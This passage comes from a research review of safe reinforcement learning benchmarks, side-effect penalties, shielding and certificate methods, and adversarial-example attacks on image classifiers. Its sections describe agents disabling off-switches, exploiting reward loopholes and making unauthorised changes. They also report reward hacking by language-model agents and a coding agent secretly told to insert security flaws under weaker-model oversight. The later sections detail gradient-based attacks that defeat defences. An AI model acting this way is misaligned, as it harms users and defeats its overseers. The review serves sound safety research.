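Here old(a|s) is the current probability of action a in state s. A_R and A_C are the action's extra reward and extra cost compared with the policy's average choice in that state, and τ controls how far the policy may move. With τ = 1.5 and λ = 1, an action with an extra reward of 1.5 and no extra cost has its weight multiplied by about 2.7. An action with an extra reward of 3 and an extra cost of 3 keeps its old weight. FOCOPS then trains the network to match the ideal policy, which requires only ordinary gradients, whereas CPO has to invert the matrix H.

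FOCOPS also carries the penalty weight λ over from one update to the next and raises it while cost is above the limit, as a Lagrangian method does. It keeps CPO's trust region but doesn't recalculate the penalty from scratch at each update, and that recalculation may have made CPO fragile.

P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization), from 2022, also builds on CPO. It uses PPO's simpler updates and a cost penalty whose weight grows while the agent is breaking the limit. Both algorithms are hybrids, so their success is evidence for combining the two approaches rather than for CPO on its own.

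### A much larger test

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a benchmark that simulates robots on a graphics processor, up to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate the same experiments would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. They tested seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds each. For each task and difficulty level, the winner is the method that earns the most reward among those with an average cost below 25.

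| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of cases within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 12% |
| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% |

(CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. Sauté shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left.)

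The comparison did not include CPO, so it provides no direct evidence about the 2019 verdict on CPO. It does bear on the other half of that verdict, the success of Lagrangian methods. PPO-Lagrangian again stayed within the cost limit most reliably, exceeding it only once, with a cost of 25.3. It again gave up a lot of reward. At the hardest level of the task with the Point robot and a series of goals, it earned a reward of 7.0, compared with 56.0 for P3O.

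Neither of the top two methods, FOCOPS and P3O, is a safe default. FOCOPS did well on navigation but barely learned to move forward in several walking tasks. One of P3O's wins came on a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. P3O earned a reward of 0.1 there, and every other method that met the limit earned 0.0. In a comparison with FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods, P3O also broke the limit the most during training on seven of the eight easiest-level tasks, which a table of final scores doesn't show.

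The PID Lagrangian method, however, did what its inventors had promised. It had less excess cost during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method broke the limit.

### How easily a ranking changes

Tomilin and colleagues used their benchmark's speed to measure how reliable such rankings are. They trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest-level tasks and calculated how uncertain the average score would be with fewer seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the interval narrower than with 20 seeds, so a researcher who stopped at three would have seen no sign that the average was unreliable.

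Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) arrive at an even stricter standard in *Position*, a study of reinforcement learning in general. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments, then drew small samples from the results to see how often the usual confidence intervals were wrong. The intervals became trustworthy only with between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the environments. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds.

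Noise this large makes single-task results in the 2019 and 2023 comparisons unreliable, but it probably doesn't explain the main 2019 result. If the uncertainty was 40% in each of the 18 Safety Gym environments and the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to about 10%, but CPO's average violation was more than 30 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian.

The choice of settings is a bigger problem, because running more seeds doesn't fix it. PPO and the methods built on it have a "clip" setting, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action. Tomilin and colleagues took their value of 0.3 from software designed for robots without safety constraints. When they lowered it to 0.1 on a task in which the Point robot pushes a block, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the setting,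 earned about 50 in the same runs, so it fell from first to last of the four. Three of its six wins in the main comparison were on the three difficulty levels of this pushing task.

Costs changed much less. In nearly all the settings they tried on two of three tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit. Whether these methods roughly meet the limit seems fairly stable, while their reward depends on tuning. CPO seems different, since new code cut its cost by a third to a half on the four navigation tasks that Ji and colleagues used to compare implementations. Ramanujam and colleagues also cite CPO as an example of an algorithm that needs sensitive tuning.

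Papers rarely tune their baselines for each environment. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) ran its on-policy baselines, which learn only from fresh data, with a standard library's recommended settings in every experiment, but it varied the settings of the off-policy methods, including its own algorithm, by environment. Using recommended settings is convenient and easy to reproduce, but if they suit an old method badly, every paper that uses them will repeat the same unfavourable result.

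### Why 25?

Safety Gym set no cost limit, but in 2026 Milosevic and colleagues called 25 the "native cost limit" of its successor. The same limit is also used for tasks that have little in common with the original ones. Episodes in CRAX last between 200 and 2,000 steps, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the limit allows 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest, compared with 2.5% in Safety Gym. In SafeOR-Gym, the limit applies to a day of running power plants hour by hour, with costs measured in different units.

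In two of CRAX's eight tasks at the easiest level, even unconstrained PPO stays below the limit of 25, so the safety score can't distinguish a method that respects the limit from one that ignores it.

A good reason for a particular limit would have to come from the task. Ray and colleagues defended limits in general by arguing that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. That point is unlikely to be 25 for a wheeled robot, a mechanical arm and a power grid alike. *SB-TRPO* argues that no positive limit makes sense where a violation means catastrophe. In its experiments, raising the limit from 0 to 15 made the older methods much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their reward.

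The best practical argument for a positive limit is that it helps researchers tell methods apart. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* recommends choosing the limit separately for each task, so that it is neither too loose nor too tight to be informative. That is a reasonable way to design an experiment, but it makes the limit part of the test rather than a standard of safety. Keeping the limit at 25 for every task also makes new results easier to compare with old ones, though only slightly when the tasks and episode lengths differ.

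Some researchers choose other limits. *RECREG* (2026), which proposes switching to a backup policy to prevent unsafe behaviour, gives its baselines, including CPO, a variable limit instead of a single number.

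## What happened to the safety problems and methods that Safety Gym could not score?

CPO, the Lagrangian methods and their successors all need a reward and a cost at every step. Two years before Safety Gym, a smaller benchmark tested whether an agent behaves safely when nobody has told it what counts as unsafe. Safety Gym did not test this. Work on some of the methods that address this problem stalled, while work on others continued in research communities with their own tests.

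### A score the agent cannot see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates eight safety problems in worlds built on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Agents may resist being switched off, cause side effects, misbehave when no supervisor is watching, or exploit loopholes in their reward. They may also modify themselves, meet conditions unlike those in training, face adversaries, or do damage while learning.

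Each world has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function R*. In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. R* subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, reports that the short route earns 45 on R but 35 on R*, while the longer one earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises R takes the short route and receives no signal of the penalty.

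R and R* differ in the first four problems and are identical in the other four. Safe exploration, Safety Gym's subject, is in the second group. It has one world, an island where a robot breaks if it enters the water, and the agent receives its distance from the water at every step.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, which learned to maximise R quite well but did badly on R* wherever the two differed. That was expected, since neither algorithm could guess what the designer had left out. A more serious weakness of the suite is that they wrote R* separately for each world, so a method could pass without solving the general problem. They proposed the worlds as minimal checks, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

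Safety Gym made the hidden score visible. The simulator normally reports a cost when the robot touches a fragile vase. But the side-effect problem remains in its original form in the easier version of the task with a series of goals, where Ray and colleagues included one vase, assigned no cost to hitting it, and used no metric that records what happens to it.

### The dispute over constraints

Besides reversibility, Ray and colleagues rejected defining safety by reward instead of constraints. Some researchers had called an agent safe if its reward never fell during training, varied little or stayed above a minimum. Ray and colleagues objected that these definitions mix up safety with success at the task, since a low reward could mean that a robot is slow or that it has hurt someone. Combining both in one number also forces the designer to decide how heavily to weigh harm against task performance,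 and there is no way to check before training which weighting gives the desired level of safety. The fixed penalties in the 2017 experiments illustrate this problem.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shared their objection that reversibility forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones, giving the example of an agent that has to break eggs to cook an omelette. But it drew the opposite conclusion. It took the example as evidence that constraints are too inflexible to serve as a general rule against side effects, and that a penalty is better because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

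The deeper objection is that somebody has to write the cost function. If the designer forgets to include vases, the agent will break them even if it stays within the cost limit, so constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) warned in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that safe reinforcement learning with a wrong objective can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms can learn costs from human feedback just as they learn rewards. They also conjectured that separate prohibitions would be easier to learn and reuse, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

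This is a reasonable reply, and I think it shows that constraints are compatible with research on specification.

 It doesn't show that they can replace that research, and Safety Gym can't test the conjecture, because the simulator always supplies the correct cost.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that works without a list of things to avoid. At each step, the agent receives its reward minus β·d, where d measures how many options its actions have destroyed:

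d = average over all states s of max(0, reach(b, s) − reach(c, s))

Here c is the current state and b is a baseline state. The function reach(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it can't get there. A state s counts only if it is less reachable from c than from b.

Suppose that pushing the box aside gives d = 0.1, pushing it into the corner gives d = 0.6, and the penalty applies once. With the rewards above, the long route scores 43 − 0.1β and the short one scores 45 − 0.6β, so the agent takes the long route if β is above 4, without anyone having to mention boxes or corners.

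The choice of baseline changed how the agent behaved. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both errors by comparing the simulated results of each action with those of doing nothing for just that step.

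With this baseline, relative reachability did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. But the team chose β separately for each world by looking at the hidden score, which a real designer couldn't do. Ray and colleagues' complaint about exchange rates therefore applies to side-effect penalties too.

The exact method also compares every pair of states, which its inventors acknowledged is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, so it could not have run on Safety Gym's continuous spaces. Even a workable approximation would have suited the benchmark badly, because Safety Gym's danger zones are circles on the ground with no physical effect. A robot that drives through one loses no options, so the method would not penalize it, but the benchmark would record a cost.

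### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the reachability of states with the ability to achieve other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and trains it on

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. If three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 2 when the agent does nothing, and 4, 8 and 1 when it smashes a machine, the changes add up to 7. The values for doing nothing add up to 20, so the penalty is 7/20 of λ, or 0.35λ.

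Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to prevent side effects in a gridworld. Their explanation is that a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer meant to specify.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue its goals. The basic version still failed the off-switch test because its formula compares only one step, while the benefit of disabling the switch comes mostly in later steps. Turner and colleagues proposed using a model of the environment to look further ahead. The method was also sensitive to the penalty weight λ, and the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

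### SafeLife

Side-effect researchers got a larger benchmark of their own in December 2019, a month after Safety Gym came out. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) based *SafeLife 1.0* on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby carry no reward.

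The benchmark measures side effects by continuing the level from the agent's final state and comparing it with a copy in which the agent never acted. It records 1,000 states of each and calculates how far cells would have to move to turn one average arrangement into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley insisted that researchers use this score only for testing, and they considered it cheating to penalise damage to green cells during training.

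Agents trained with PPO and no penalty became competent within two million steps, but their side effects stopped falling early in training. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped somewhat in static levels, but in levels where new cells appear at random, it gave the agent a reason to destroy their source, much like the agent that removed the sushi.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Random goals over the full grid would have been too hard to learn, so they trained a small network to compress what the agent sees into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward.

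| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Removing, easy | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

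The last row is the most encouraging because only that task has a world that changes by itself. In the static tasks, a penalty for any change nearly measures the hidden score, which makes the simple method look better than it is. But Turner and colleagues tested their agents on the training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of those levels. They also found that a large enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving.

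These results justified further work but did not show that the problem was solved. AUP was therefore not *filtered*, and *buried* fits only partly, since the method had a benchmark designed for it and technical problems that Safety Gym did not cause. Some later work changed direction. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent, an arrangement closer to Safety Gym's visible cost. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) placed AUP within a broader study of why agents might seek power. Constrained reinforcement learning mainly lost a problem to study, since its standard tests no longer measured what an agent does to things nobody mentioned.

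### Human intervention and shielding

Another way to keep an agent safe is to check each action before it happens. In the simplest version, a person watches the agent and replaces dangerous actions. Leike and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal to learn a fail-safe policy that takes over when the agent is about to break a constraint. Ray and colleagues cited the same work as an encouraging example of constrained reinforcement learning but did not test it.

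Shielding replaces the person with a formal rule. The designer writes a requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the arm never moves while the door is open". An algorithm combines the requirement with some knowledge of how the environment works to derive a shield, which rejects actions that could lead to a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes one system in which agents learned better with the shield than without it. The main drawback of shielding is the prior knowledge it needs, because a shield can't reject an action whose consequences it can't predict.

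A researcher can put a shield between the agent and Safety Gym's simulator, but it is hard to build one for a robot that senses its surroundings through simulated lidar in a room that changes every episode. Ray and colleagues also warned that methods that correct actions can be sensitive to how the simulator encodes actions, and that their own encoding, a mix of hand-tuning and default settings, might not be the best. A shield's poor score could therefore be due to the encoding.

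Shielding survived under several names, including safety filters and supervisors, and RECREG, with its backup policy, belongs to the same family. Shielding mostly lost its name and visibility. Human intervention lost more because its main drawback is the supervisor time it requires, and Safety Gym's three metrics don't count how often someone has to step in, so a method that needs less supervision gets no credit for it.

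### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control engineers have long used mathematical certificates to prove that a system behaves well. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. If it falls everywhere except at the target state, the system must settle there. A barrier function h marks the edge of a safe region, with h ≤ 0 inside and h > 0 outside. A controller keeps the system inside if it always satisfies a condition such as

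rate of change of h ≤ −αh

where α is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may rise shrinks to zero too.

For example, if a robot is driving toward a wall x metres away, with h = −x and α = 0.5 per second, the condition limits its speed toward the wall to 0.5x metres per second. The robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, but only 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. If the learned policy outputs 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, a safety filter reduces the speed to 2, the nearest permitted value. The robot never hits the wall, even early in training, provided that it moves as the equation assumes.

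That proviso makes these methods a poor fit for Safety Gym. The guarantee depends on knowing how actions change h, which is easy for a speed command and difficult for a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The benchmark's scoring also gives no credit for a proof. Under the pass-first rule, an agent with a proven cost of zero and one with an average cost of 24 both pass. The second wins if it earns more reward, unless the comparison also considers the first agent's lower cost rate.

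Certificate methods grew despite being a poor fit for Safety Gym. Kushwaha and Biron report that methods combining Lyapunov and barrier functions became the most active part of the area after 2022. They also describe a decisive shift since 2017 toward methods that learn without an explicit model, so the area now depends less on known dynamics. Their review excluded constrained reinforcement learning without certificates, so it doesn't cover the whole field, but it is good evidence that a method can survive a benchmark that doesn't suit it. Control researchers had their own journals, theory and test problems. They also have safe-control-gym, a benchmark suite that gives algorithms access to the equations of motion.

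Certific
ate and filter methods still have weaknesses that the robot benchmarks might have exposed. According to Kushwaha and Biron, certificates can become invalid when a neural network only approximates them or when conditions change. With a strict filter, there may be no action that satisfies its condition, or the robot may stop permanently. The main obstacle to wider use is still scaling to systems with many dimensions or incomplete observations, as in Safety Gym's harder tasks. Being left out did these methods little harm, but readers who follow only the constrained-learning tables see limits on average cost and no hard guarantees.

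### Side effects in language-model agents

The side-effect problem has returned with language models that send emails, edit calendars and write code. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found that 15.2% of runs caused "collateral damage", such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% made unauthorised changes. When the request was ambiguous, the violation rate was 38.8%. This benchmark counts changes the user did not authorise as harm, whereas relative reachability measures harm by the options that are lost. Authorisation is probably the better test for office work, since an email to the wrong person is a mistake even if the sender can correct it later.

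The old gridworlds are also being used again. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text and tested four models from 2025 or earlier, without telling them the goal or the safety rules. In the box world, the models' average gaps between visible and hidden scores ranged from 6.4 to 9.5 points. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner, so every model must have left the box stuck in most episodes. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, though not on this world, and tried to fix their failures with exploration prompts, longer histories and finer-grained feedback, but not with a side-effect penalty.

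*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explicitly traces its subject to work by Krakovna and colleagues and to later research on learning which actions are reversible. It also describes guards that check a language model's tool calls as it works, including one that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. That guard combines the idea of a shield with the older concern about irreversibility.

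*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the most direct use of the old mathematics. It keeps AUP's formula but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models that act as overseers. The method penalizes an action if its scores differ from those of a cautious default. In a test on 300 software problems, a coding agent secretly received instructions to insert a security flaw about half the time. Always choosing the agent's most thorough solution solved 29% of the problems but let a flaw through in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, the method let a flaw through in exactly 5% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems, only slightly more than the 12% solved by always choosing the minimal solution.

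Overman and Bayati also addressed AUP's old problem of how to choose λ, the weight on its penalty. Their rule adjusts λ according to the observed harm, using the same update as Lagrangian methods. The weight no longer has to be picked by hand, but someone now has to detect the harm, which the original side-effect penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

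## How did standard attacks eliminate most defences against adversarial examples?

Failure is easier to establish for a defence against adversarial examples than for a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which can fail a benchmark because someone chose bad settings for it. If an attacker changes an image within the agreed limits and the model misclassifies it, the defence has failed on that image, however the attacker found the change. Between 2016 and 2020, a fairly small group of researchers attacked dozens of published defences. Most of those that relied on neither adversarial training nor a mathematical proof gave little protection.

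### Bounded changes and projected gradient descent

Under the usual threat model, the attacker can change every pixel slightly. An image is a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel, and the attacker may change each number by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, so this limit allows a change of up to 8 in either direction. Most studies also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights.

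With the weights, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label y. The gradient shows which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step attack based on this, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Every number moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images that this method produced. A single jump can overshoot, however, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

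x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 out of 255, the permitted maximum is 108, and the gradient keeps pointing upward. With steps of 2, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so Π puts it back at 108.

### Adversarial training

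Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for defence as well as attack. They wrote the defender's problem as

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for any permitted change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly.

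This works only if PGD comes close to solving the inner problem, since a network trained on weak attacks may learn to resist only those. Mądry and colleagues saw this happen with the one-step attack. At larger values of ε, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. To check PGD itself, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

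Their claims were modest. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unmodified images, so the defence lowered that accuracy by about eight points and still failed on more than half of the attacked images. The researchers published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

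### Gradient masking

PGD fails if the gradient carries no useful information. A defence can remove that information without making the network any safer, which is called gradient masking.

A simple example is a classifier that takes a single pixel value x, computes the score 10(x − 0.45), and answers "cat" if the score is negative and "dog" if it is positive. A defence rounds x to the nearest tenth before the classifier uses it. If x is 0.43, it rounds to 0.4, which gives a score of −0.5 and the answer "cat". Moving x to 0.431 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. PGD follows the gradient, so it leaves x where it is, and the tester records the image as robust. But raising x by 0.03 to 0.46, which is within the usual limit of 0.031, makes it round to 0.5, and the score becomes +0.5 and the answer "dog".

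The rounding gives no protection here, because the answer switches at 0.45 with or without it. An attacker can bypass the rounding by leaving it out when computing the gradient. The slope is then 10, so PGD moves x upward and the attack soon succeeds against the full classifier, including the rounding.

### Defensive distillation and ten detectors

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network produces, was an early and prominent case of gradient masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed the gain to a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients, which in hindsight should have been a warning of gradient masking.

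*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that standard attacks fail on networks defended by distillation because these networks feed very large numbers into the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner scaled the numbers down and made two other small changes to an existing attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. A month later, they presented three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. These succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks, and they hoped other researchers would adopt them as a benchmark.

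Some researchers then tried to detect adversarial images and reject them, which seemed easier than classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know that a detector existed. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. Against these attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

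The best of the ten defences runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags any image on which the runs disagree. It caught 60% of the adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. If they had stopped there, the defence would have looked fairly good. But their loss function was hard to optimise, so they replaced it with one that averages over many fixed copies of the randomised network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as for an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken". They also had to rebuild seven of the ten methods, because the inventors had not released their code.

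### The defences of ICLR 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a proof. Taking the sample from a single conference makes it harder to suspect the attackers of picking easy targets. Seven of the nine papers relied on gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

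They found three causes of masking and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forward but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient.
- Some defences add randomness, so that a single gradient is mostly noise. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences run a long chain of computations before classifying the image, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables and avoids differentiating through the chain.

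Thermometer encoding works much like the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the encoding and cut accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. In the original paper, adversarial images made on a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so the white-box attack must have been faulty.

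Two defences did not mask gradients. One was adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its claims. The other was a variant with much weaker claims, which also held.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

After these defeats, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and circumvented all of them. The table gives five of the results on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

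| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |

The two defences that kept some accuracy did barely better, or no better, than similar networks without them. The network behind mixup inference scores 42.5% without the defence, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net, which reconstructs images after randomly deleting pixels, scores 32%, while the same architecture reaches 40% or more with adversarial training alone. Twelve of the thirteen teams that proposed the defences replied to Tramèr and colleagues, and all confirmed that the attacks worked.

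The attacks needed no new techniques. Ensemble diversity, for example, trains several networks to differ in how they rate the wrong answers. Its inventors tested it with only ten steps of PGD and reported 48% accuracy, a figure that mostly reflected the attack's settings. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image it fell to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, lowered it to zero.

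### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to take those settings out of the defence authors' hands. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.
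- The second uses the same procedure with a different loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

The second attack deals with the problem that defensive distillation had exposed. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the size of the network's scores. If the scores for the three likeliest classes are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of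 logits ratio, divides one gap between scores by another:

loss = −(score of correct class − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 10, 8 and 5, this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. With scores of 1,000, 800 and 500, it is still −0.4. (The version that aims at particular classes has a slightly different denominator.)

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Each attack's results on three CIFAR-10 models show why Croce and Hein wanted several different attacks. The figures are percentages of images the model still classified correctly.

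| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The second model seems almost invulnerable when tested only with cross-entropy, but the new loss defeats it on every image. FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all, a defence that deliberately destroys gradients, while Square Attack was the most effective against it. On the adversarially trained model, the three attacks that use gradients give results within half a point of each other, as expected if nothing is hiding the gradient.

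Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and one was 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. They also ran nine tests on models with a random component, testing some models at two limits. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

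Fixed settings prevent researchers from unintentionally overestimating their own defence by stopping the tuning of an attack too early. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines had overestimated their defences. Fixed settings also make results comparable, since a difference between two models no longer depends on who ran the attack. AutoAttack exposed the overestimates with about as much computation as the original tests had used on average.

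### Why adversarial training survived

AutoAttack changed the ranking considerably when Croce and Hein used it to test 25 models on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255. The model from Mądry and colleagues rose from 17th by published figures to 10th under AutoAttack. The two models with the highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, which put them 17th and 22nd. The most robust models all used variations on adversarial training, and the top two also used extra training data.

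Adversarial training survived largely because it gives the attacker a usable gradient and trains the network on what the attacker finds, so later attacks had few hidden weaknesses to uncover. Its inventors had also tested it with a strong attack from the start, so their claims were modest enough to hold up. However, both models that fell from the top of the list also came from methods that their inventors called adversarial training. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net made adversarial training less effective, probably because the attacks used during training were too weak.

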